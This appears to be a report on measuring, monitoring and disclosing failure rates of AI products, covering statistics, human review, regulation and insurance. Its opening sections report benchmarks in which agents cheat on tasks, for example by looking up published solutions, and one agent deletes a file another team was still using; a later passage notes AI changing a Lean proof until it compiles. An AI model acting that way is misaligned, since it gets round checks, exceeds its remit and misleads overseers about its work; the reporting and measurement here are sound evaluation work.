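Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes failure rates for individual models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published rate for each of 20 models is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

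Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The interval is wide partly because there are only 25 scenarios. It is narrow enough to distinguish Opus 5.5 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but too wide to show whether Opus 5.5 cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. A paired comparison by scenario would give a clearer answer.

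A buyer can't treat the 4.1% as a product's failure rate, because an agent can fail without cheating and Gray Swan did not choose its scenarios to match any one customer's work. But the definition, the unit and the number of scenarios are public, and most vendors publish less than that about their own products.

Cheating can also make other failure rates too low. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the apparent failure rate was 58.5%. It rose to 73.9% after Kouremetis removed the runs in which the models had cheated, for example by looking up a published solution.

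Stricter instructions reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. So a developer who changes a prompt can't assume that a rate measured with the old prompt still applies, or reliably predict whether the new rate will be higher or lower.

### Why a measured rate expires

A failure rate applies only to the product version, mix of work and period in which it was measured. LexisNexis said an upgrade had made test results out of date, which is generally a reasonable argument. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so a buyer who relied on the older figure would have overestimated the newer model's rate more than threefold. The next update could just as easily make a product worse.

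The model is only one of the things that can change. In the claims example, the vendor might edit the prompt or replace the software that reads scanned letters, and an insurer might rewrite its policies. The vendor may not know that the model has changed, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

A product can also get worse without changing, because an answer that was once right can go out of date. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions, partly on whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time. Many answers were accurate, and chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. However, they sometimes presented old information as current after a policy or figure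 had changed.

Asking a chatbot the same questions once a day can show that its answers vary, but not why. A different answer on Monday could be random variation or the result of an update on Sunday night. Asking each question several times on the same day would help separate the two. If a chatbot gives one answer all ten times on Sunday and a different one all ten times on Monday, something has probably changed. With only 22 questions, the results also can't give a general failure rate for chatbots.

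### When to retest

Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals, because reliability may decline unnoticed as the world moves away from the original test conditions. They don't specify an interval, and no single one would suit every product. A vendor can set its own rule in advance. For the invented claims product, the rule might require a new test:

- before the release of a new model, prompt, retrieval step or scanning tool
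- when a new type of claim, or a customer with a very different mix of claims, starts using the product
- after six months without any known change
- whenever monitoring suggests that the failure rate has risen

When it releases a new version, the vendor can rerun the old 400 files to see which results changed, but it should publish a rate measured on a fresh sample.

The rule also needs a pass mark. Suppose the vendor releases a new version only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 8%. With 400 new summaries, that allows at most 21 failures. A new version whose true failure rate is still 5% would miss this mark about 35% of the time by chance.

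If the upper end only has to be below 10%, the vendor can accept up to 28 failures. An unchanged product then passes about 97% of the time, and one whose failure rate has doubled to 10% passes about 2% of the time. A version that fails on 7% of summaries would still pass more than half the time. The vendor needs a larger sample or a file-by-file comparison with the old version to catch a decline that small.

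### Monitoring a live product

Between full tests, a vendor can watch for changes with a control chart, a method that factories have used since the 1920s. It checks a sample of the same size at regular intervals, plots the failure rate, and investigates if a point falls above a limit. The usual limit is three standard errors above the normal rate:

upper limit = p + 3√( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the normal failure rate and n is the number of outputs in each sample. If the claims vendor has experts check 100 random summaries a week, the limit is 5% + 3 × 2.2%, or about 11.5%, so twelve or more failures in a week would set off the alarm. At five minutes per summary, the checking takes about eight hours a week. The experts could instead check 400 summaries at the end of each month, with the alarm set at 34 or more failures.

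| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm from 100 summaries in a week | Chance of an alarm from 400 summaries in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 86% |

These figures assume that the summaries are independent. The weekly chart gives a false alarm about once every four or five years. If the failure rate doubles, the chart will detect it after three or four weeks on average. A rise from 5% to 7% would take about 21 weeks to detect, so the failure rate may have risen even if the chart has raised no alarm.

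The chart also depends on knowing the normal rate. The vendor estimated 5% from only 400 summaries, so the true rate could have been 7.6% from the start. In that case, the chart would raise an alarm in about 8% of weeks without any change in the product. The vendor should recalculate the limit once it has a few months of results.

An LLM judge can detect smaller changes because it can check far more summaries. The judge in the claims example flags 8% of summaries in normal conditions. If it grades 10,000 a month, the three-standard-error limit is about 8.8%. A rise of two percentage points in the true failure rate would raise the flagged rate to about 9.5% and almost certainly set off the alarm that month. But a change in the judge's accuracy could also set it off, so experts need to grade a sample before the vendor concludes that the product is worse.

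An alarm may also mean that the mix of claims has changed. The product failed on 11% of storm claims and 3% of motor claims, and storm claims made up a quarter of the original sample. If a bad winter raised their share to 60%, the overall failure rate would rise from 5% to 7.8% even if the product stayed the same. Separate charts for motor and storm claims would stay level, so the vendor would know to work on storm claims instead of undoing its last update.

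## Failure rates of work that people check

Clients and claimants rarely receive a language model's raw output. A consultant edits the draft report, a programmer reviews the code, and a claims handler compares the summary with the file. What matters to the people who rely on that work is the residual failure rate, the rate left after this checking:

residual failure rate = raw failure rate × share of failures that reviewers miss + rate of failures that reviewers introduce

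In the hypothetical insurance claims example, an insurer tests its handlers by planting 20 errors in summaries. The handlers catch 14 and miss 6, or 30%. If the raw failure rate is 5%, then 1.5% of summaries (5% × 30%) are still faulty after checking, or 15 per thousand.

With only 20 planted errors, the Wilson interval for the catch rate is wide, from 48% to 85%, so the residual rate could be from 0.7% to 2.6% even if the 5% raw rate were exact. The raw rate's own interval is 3.3% to 7.6%. To combine the two, the insurer can take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. It then squares the distances from each estimate to its limit, adds the squares and takes the square root. The combined interval is about 0.6% to 3.0%.

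The calculation so far assumes that handlers read every summary and never make one worse. If they also spoil 0.5% of summaries by changing something that was right, the residual rate rises to 2%. If they read only half of the summaries and spoil none, they catch 35% of the failures and 3.25% of summaries remain faulty.

The insurer could instead measure the residual rate directly by having independent experts grade a random sample of finished summaries. Six failures in 400 would give a rate of 1.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 3.2%. This method includes errors that handlers introduce, and it doesn't depend on how realistic the planted errors are. But it takes about 33 hours of expert time. An insurer that already knows the raw rate gets similar precision from 20 planted errors.

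### Planting errors fairly

A planted-error test measures the catch rate only for errors like the planted ones. If the insurer plants misspelt names but the product's real failures are missing exclusions, the measured catch rate will be far too high. The insurer can avoid this by taking correct summaries of its own claims and planting the kinds of failure that experts found in the 400 summaries, in the same proportions.

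The handlers should come across the planted errors in their normal work, at their usual speed. Twenty errors spread over 2,000 summaries raise the share of faulty summaries only from 5% to about 6%. If the same twenty errors were in a special batch of 40, everyone would know to look harder. It's reasonable to warn staff that tests happen, without saying when, and to promise that nobody will use the results against individual handlers.

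A few rules about counting also matter:

- An error counts as caught only if the handler corrects it properly. Noticing a wrong payout limit and replacing it with another wrong one is a miss.
- Someone outside the test keeps a list of the planted errors and removes any that survive before they affect a payment.
- The insurer also records changes to summaries that were already correct, because these show how often handlers introduce errors.

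With 80 planted errors and the same 70% catch rate, the interval would narrow to 59–79%. Severe failures need a separate test, because 20 planted errors in the original mix would include only two severe ones.

### Why people miss errors

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a claim summary is a different task, but a handler who has approved 50 good summaries in a row could also become more likely to miss a bad one.

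If people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer, improving a product brings a smaller benefit than the drop in its raw failure rate suggests. Suppose an update cuts the claims product's raw rate from 5% to 1%, but the handlers' catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. The residual rate then falls from 1.5% to 0.6%. It would have fallen to 0.3% if the catch rate had stayed the same. An insurer should therefore repeat the planted-error test after a major improvement to the product as well as after a decline.

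AI training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. The trial was small and the scores don't measure how often doctors caught the errors, but it shows that trained professionals who were free to ignore bad advice often didn't.

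### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Companies seldom plant errors, so researchers look for traces of missed ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. They reached that goal after ten months, and by then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

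Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and people checked the work less often and less thoroughly.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of the pull requests without comment, and that share hardly changed. These reviewers may have read the changes carefully or not at all.

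He and colleagues used reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, as an indirect measure of quality, because developers usually revert a change when it has caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. Developers also weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks.

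This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the researchers conclude no more than that, but it doesn't give a residual failure rate. A bad change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it, so the revert rate misses security holes that nobody has found yet. People who check less carefully before a release may also check less carefully afterwards, so the revert rate could stay flat while faults increased. The company could measure how often its checks miss faults by planting known bugs in a sample of changes and counting how many get through.

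The pattern is weaker in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it. A company that reports "people review our AI's code" should say what share of it they review, since both studies found that many changes received no human review.

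### Literature screening and lost evidence

Reviewers can't catch errors in material they never see. For example, a systematic review, which collects all the studies on a question, starts with thousands of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant. LLMs increasingly do the first sorting, and people then read what the model kept. They will throw out irrelevant studies, but nobody checks the studies the model discarded, so the catch rate for relevant ones among them is zero.

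Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, use "lost evidence" to mean the share of relevant studies that the model discards. They reanalysed data from a software engineering review with 9,695 articles, 515 of them relevant. The last row of the table, calculated for comparison, represents a program that rejects every article.

| Model | Relevant, kept | Relevant, lost | Irrelevant, kept | Accuracy | Lost evidence |
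|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 326 | 213 | 94.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 226 | 331 | 94.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 30 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 515 | 0 | 94.7% | 100% |

The most accurate of the three models missed nearly two thirds of the relevant studies, and a program that does nothing useful would have been more accurate. GPT-4o was by far the least accurate but was the best choice for most purposes. With GPT-4o, people would have had to read 2,228 articles instead of 9,695 and would have missed 30 relevant studies. All three models are old, so these rates don't describe current products.

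The right balance depends on how much worse it is to lose a relevant study than to read an irrelevant one. Madeyski and colleagues suggest giving each relevant study ten times the weight of an irrelevant one, and they build this weight into a correlation score that is zero for random guessing. They acknowledge having no independent basis for the number ten. But the exact number has limited importance, because in the 12 reviews where weighting changed which model came out best, the change typically occurred once a relevant study counted about three times as much as an irrelevant one.

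A reader can apply a different weight only if the researchers publish the full confusion matrix, which counts correct and incorrect decisions separately for relevant and irrelevant studies. Of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined, seven published the matrix, and seven reported an interval or another measure of variability. Five claimed that an LLM saved work, but none of those five accounted for the consequences of the relevant studies it missed.

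Madeyski and colleagues are partly right about intervals. If people have already labelled every abstract in one finished review, there is no sampling error within that review, and an interval makes sense only for a claim about other reviews. A team that instead tests an LLM on a random sample before trusting it with the rest does need an interval. The random draw justifies using a formula based on the binomial distribution, such as Wilson's, even if some abstracts are much harder than others, provided that the sample is a small part of the whole. Madeyski and colleagues advise against such formulas because abstracts are not independent and identical, but that objection is too strong for a simple random sample.

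The more serious difficulty is that a sample of 300 abstracts from the review in the table would include only about 16 relevant studies. If the model missed one of them, the measured miss rate would be 6%, with an interval from about 1% to 28%.

An abstract wrongly discarded at this stage also isn't always a loss to the finished review. In one data set that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT wrongly discarded 16 of 64 relevant abstracts, but only two of the 16 still counted as lost evidence after people had screened the full texts. In a second data set, the number fell from 35 to four. Anyone who quotes a loss rate should therefore say which stage it applies to.

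*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating literature reviews, published up to June 2025. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of papers that used software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of papers that used LLMs. The makers of those products may have published test results elsewhere. The gap may also arise because people who build a system write about how well it works, while people who buy one write about other subjects. Even so, readers of the papers without evaluations can't tell how the product performed on the task at hand.

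Of 118 LLM papers whose overall verdict was purely positive, 52% reported that the tool fell short of the reliability or performance its job required. Zabaleta and Lin conclude that "useful" and "adequate for delegation" are different claims. For example, a tool that wrongly discards 6% of relevant studies may be very useful to a team that searches the discarded studies by other means, but unacceptable to a team that doesn't.

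### Counting corrections after delivery

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a 237-page report on welfare compliance to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model in preparing it, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The government department said the recommendations still stood.

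Rudge reported up to 20 errors. That number isn't a failure rate, because it depends on how much of the report Rudge checked and what kinds of error a specialist in welfare law would spot. The case is also not evidence about Deloitte's other reports. It does show that the company's own checks missed errors that someone could have found by looking up the references. Deloitte did not tell readers in the original report that those references needed extra care.

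On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), reports that OpenAI revised 14 others. Some of the revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, and one updated a citation.

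Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4%. This is a lower bound on the failure rate, because a manuscript is counted only once somebody has found a fatal error in it, and after one day most of the 722 had probably had few readers. Adding the 14 revisions gives 2.4%, but that figure combines broken proofs with an outdated reference. The three withdrawals also aren't independent, since they came from a single mistake.

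The 722 manuscripts are also a selected group. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore released results on roughly 9% of them. A mathematician giving the model a new problem needs to know its success rate across all attempts, while someone citing one of the manuscripts needs the error rate among released results.

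Counting corrections also penalises the people who check most carefully, which gives consultants and their staff another reason to keep quiet. Checking a random sample avoids this. If specialists checked a random 60 of the roughly 400 manuscripts without machine-checkable code and found no fatal error, the rule of three would put that group's failure rate below 5%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises statistics on attempted problems and describes rules for revising papers, but gives no error rate.

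### When a computer checks the work

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the code compiles, with no placeholders for missing steps and no extra assumptions, the theorem stated in the code is proved. Readers then need to know which theorem the computer checked, rather than an error rate estimated from a sample of proofs.

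Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a theorem's statement in Lean can differ from the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this mistake within seconds, but some recent theorems need thousands of lines of definitions just to state.

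Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 (13%) whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only "45% have Lean code" might assume it did.

Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores.

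A checked theorem can also come with a faulty written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match OpenAI's written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't rely on the computer's check, because it checked a different argument.

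For machine-checked work, a supplier should report how much of the work the check covers, exactly what the computer verified, and who confirmed that this matches the claim. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. This is only weak evidence that machine checking prevents such errors, because more than half of all the papers had no code, and a single random error would probably have occurred in one of those anyway.

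The claims vendor could use the same approach on a smaller scale. A program can compare the payout limit and date of loss in every summary with the insurer's policy database. The vendor would report those two items as machine-checked and explain how it makes sure that the program opens the right policy. It would measure a failure rate for everything else.

### What a practitioner should state

Someone who delivers a single report can't run a long series of tests, but can say what happened. The checklist in *PRISMA-LLM* is a good model, although it covers systematic reviews and no standards body has adopted it. Zabaleta and Lin ask authors to state who reviewed the AI's output, what proportion they checked independently, how they handled corrections and who took final responsibility. They also ask for the errors found. For other kinds of work, a practitioner should state:

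- which parts AI drafted, researched or calculated, and with which product and version
- which of those parts people checked, and what share of the items in them
- how they checked, since opening a cited source is different from seeing whether the reference looks plausible
- who did it, and whether that person had also written the draft
- how many errors they found, of what kinds, and what they did about them

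A consultant might write, "An LLM drafted sections 2 to 4. I opened all 120 sources and compared each with the sentence that cites it. Nine did not support the sentence, and I replaced them. A colleague then rechecked 30 of the 120 at random and found one more error."

The nine errors show how the draft performed. The colleague found one error in 30 references, which gives an estimated residual error rate of about 3%, with an interval from roughly 1% to 17%, so about three of the other 90 references may still be wrong. Ninety is few enough that the colleague should check them all.

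Two people who check the same draft separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with eight in common. The second person found eight of the first person's 12, a catch rate of two thirds. If that rate applies to all the errors, the second person's 10 are two thirds of the total, so there were about 15. Together they found 14, which leaves about one. This estimate assumes that each person's finds are independent of the other's. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, more than one will remain.

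## What laws, standards and contracts require

Most vendors and consultants who disclose a failure rate do so by choice. The main exception will begin in December 2027, when the European Union's AI Act will require the makers of some products to declare a level of accuracy. The Act does not mention error margins, and the official guidance that recommends them is voluntary. Buyers and insurers who know what to ask for can demand more than the law requires.

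### Accuracy levels under the EU AI Act

The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. The company that makes such a system, called the provider, must supply instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use it. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics", that the provider has tested and that users can expect. They must also cover:

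- known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level
- performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned when it first assessed the system's compliance
- necessary maintenance, including software updates

The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy. It also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a provider can't rely indefinitely on a test of an old version.

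Neither article mentions a confidence interval or a sample size. If the Act applied to the invented claims product, the vendor could apparently comply by writing "95% of summaries are accurate". The vendor would also have to disclose that the product does worse on storm claims, because that is a known circumstance. Article 13 requires the information to be "complete, correct and clear", so a regulator could argue that a percentage from a very small test is incomplete without its margin, but the text doesn't settle this.

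The articles also don't define accuracy, so the vendor might declare that 99.7% of facts are correct instead of declaring that 95% of summaries are. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, attributes much of the difficulty to applying one set of provisions to very different technologies and uses. Article 15 leaves the details to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

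European standards could supply the missing definitions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, according to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia, which is adopting the same text, lists it as a project whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. The presumption applies only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, and the Serbian listing shows no such citation.

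### Which products the Act reaches, and when

High-risk systems include stand-alone products for fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services. They also include AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Summarising motor and storm claims isn't on the list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invented product. They probably wouldn't apply to most general chatbots and coding agents either, unless their makers intend them for a listed use. A chatbot's maker must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, but doesn't have to tell them how often it is wrong.

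The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The EU signed it less than a month before that date, and it took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market, so a provider that launches a system before the deadline may not have to declare the system's accuracy until it changes the design significantly.

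Some products may never come fully under these articles. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the amendment removes machinery from the Act's direct application, and that the Commission can limit the Act where a sector's own law has similar requirements.

Article 13 requires providers to give customers the accuracy figure but doesn't require them to publish it. However, the Act as passed in 2024 makes providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems upload their instructions to an EU database that anyone can search. That would let a job applicant or a rival company read the declared accuracy of a recruitment tool. Most of these providers assess their own compliance, and national authorities can investigate afterwards, so the figure may appear before anyone independent has checked it.

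### Health software in the United States

The United States has a similar requirement for some health software but is about to drop it. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 pieces of information about that tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these "source attributes" include how the developer validated the tool, how well it performs, and its known risks and limits. Regulators call this set of information a model card.

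Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified software. The cards therefore reached a large share of American hospitals and doctors, although only users of the software could read them.

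On 26 October 2026, the federal office for health IT, known as ONC, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes the model cards and the accompanying duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 27 December, except for some provisions that follow on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes, but the final rule removes only 14.

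When ONC proposed removing the cards, it argued that they had no demonstrated clinical usefulness and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The point about usefulness has some merit, because a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 fields about a sepsis alert. But a hospital's purchasing team may read them once and choose a different product, a benefit that wouldn't show up at the bedside. After the change, a large hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, but a small clinic may lack the bargaining power to do so.

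### AI in medical devices

Software that counts as a medical device faces a stronger check, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many such products before companies can sell them. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what to submit for that review. It covers performance validation, labelling, monitoring after release and a public summary, and includes an example model card.

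Every page of FDA's draft guidance carries the words "Draft – Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only contain recommendations. FDA placed the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda. But in practice, a company that ignores a recommendation has to satisfy reviewers in some other way, so the draft matters more than its legal status suggests.

FDA also partly addresses the problem that a measured failure rate may no longer apply once a product changes. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, and if the agency accepts it, changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that such a plan includes performance requirements for the changed product. The claims vendor could similarly write its pass mark for new versions into its contracts. FDA's guidance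 on what to put in a plan for an AI device, final since August 2025, is also nonbinding.

### Guidance on testing and reporting

Several government bodies have published advice on testing language models that is more explicit about error margins than the laws are. The US standards institute NIST released a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The intended readers are technical staff at organisations that build, buy or test AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying any claims based on the results.

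Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers behind the twelve reliability metrics, supports the draft but treats repeated runs of each task as essential, whereas the draft presents them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also asks testers to report the worst outcomes and how much outcomes vary in severity. The researchers add that claims should depend on how people will use the product, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

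A companion report, AI 800-3, addresses which tasks an interval covers, which testers often leave vague. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. In the claims example, eight of the 20 failed files succeeded when rerun. Based on that result, random variation between runs on the same 400 files gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. For similar files that the vendor hasn't tested, the simple margin is 2.1 points. A vendor could calculate the narrower margin correctly and print it, but an insurer buying the product needs the wider one because it will send the product new files.

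Canada's guidance is the plainest about intervals. In a blog post, Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. The institute also asks evaluators to disclose:

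- the version and settings of the product or model
- whether an LLM judge did the grading, with its version and prompt
- how far people audited the judge's grades
- any relationship with the product's developer

The post makes two common mistakes about intervals. It treats an interval as a forecast of scores on a repeat test, and it suggests that overlapping intervals leave no reason to prefer one model over another.

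The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the EU and Japan, published joint advice in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It focuses on models rather than finished products and does not cover how to interpret results.

Arawjo objects that such guidance recommends intervals and steps to address judge error but often doesn't specify a method, especially for small samples. A developer could therefore follow this advice and still mislead readers by publishing a Wald interval around raw judge scores. None of these documents is binding, but an insurer could make the NIST draft binding on its suppliers by requiring bidders to report their results in line with it.

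### Terms of service and uptime guarantees

Contracts usually make the customer bear the risk of errors. In the version of its terms of use that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI warns that "Output may not always be accurate" and declines to promise that the service will be "accurate or error free". These clauses are public but don't include an error rate.

Uptime guarantees don't cover accuracy. A cloud provider that misses its uptime target typically gives the customer a credit towards future bills, but the customer gets no credit for a wrong summary delivered on time. If the claims vendor guarantees accuracy to an insurer and the model's supplier guarantees only availability, the vendor has to pay for the model's mistakes itself.

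### Paying for successful results

Some vendors charge only when their product succeeds, which seems to give them a strong reason to reduce failures, but the billing definition of success can include wrong answers. Intercom, a customer service software company, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, so Intercom also charged when a customer believed a wrong answer and left.

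The same thing could happen with claims. Suppose the vendor charges $2 for each summary that a handler accepts without correction. Of 10,000 summaries, 500 are faulty. The handlers catch 350 and accept the other 150, so the failure rate calculated from the invoices is 3.5%, when the actual rate is 5%, and the insurer pays $300 for faulty summaries. The vendor would earn more if the handlers checked less carefully.

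An insurer can reduce this problem by having experts audit a random sample of accepted summaries and cutting the bill by the percentage that fail. Outcome pricing at least makes both companies record successes and failures, which many teams otherwise never do. Those records stay private unless the contract lets someone publish them.

### Warranties with a number in them

A warranty could commit the vendor to a maximum failure rate. For example, experts could check 400 random summaries of one insurer's claims each year, and the vendor would pay a refund if the measured failure rate exceeded the limit. The two sides would have to allow for the measured rate differing from the true rate by chance.

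If the vendor promises a failure rate of no more than 5%, the rate it measured, it will owe a refund in about 44% of years even if the true rate stays at 5%. A limit of 8%, or 32 failures, protects the vendor from bad luck, because an unchanged product would trigger a refund less than 1% of the time. The promise is still meaningful to the insurer, because a product whose failure rate had doubled to 10% would trigger a refund about 90% of the time.

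The limit also has to suit the customer's mix of claims. If half of an insurer's claims come from storms, it should expect a 7% failure rate, and an 8% limit would lead to a refund in about one year out of five even if the product got no worse. The vendor could offer that insurer separate limits for motor and storm claims, with a larger sample for each.

### How insurers treat AI errors

Insurers have started to separate AI errors from the other risks they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company whose insurer adopts one may not be covered if its chatbot gives a harmful answer. Other firms sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs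 worse than expected. Anyone claiming under such a policy has to show how well the product performed at the start.

A wide error margin can also make insurance more expensive. Suppose an insurance company buys cover for severe failures in 10,000 claim summaries a year, its handlers miss 30% of those failures, and each missed failure costs $4,000.

| Test behind the estimate | Severe failure rate (95% interval) | Expected yearly loss | Yearly loss at the interval's upper end |
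|---|---|---|---|
| 2 severe failures in 400 | 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) | $60,000 | $216,000 |
| 20 severe failures in 4,000 | 0.5% (0.3% to 0.8%) | $60,000 | About $92,000 |

A cautious underwriter who prices at the upper end would charge less than half as much after the larger test, even though the measured rate is the same. The saving of roughly $124,000 a year could easily pay for checking another 3,600 summaries, which takes about 300 hours. The calculation assumes that handlers catch severe failures as often as other failures.

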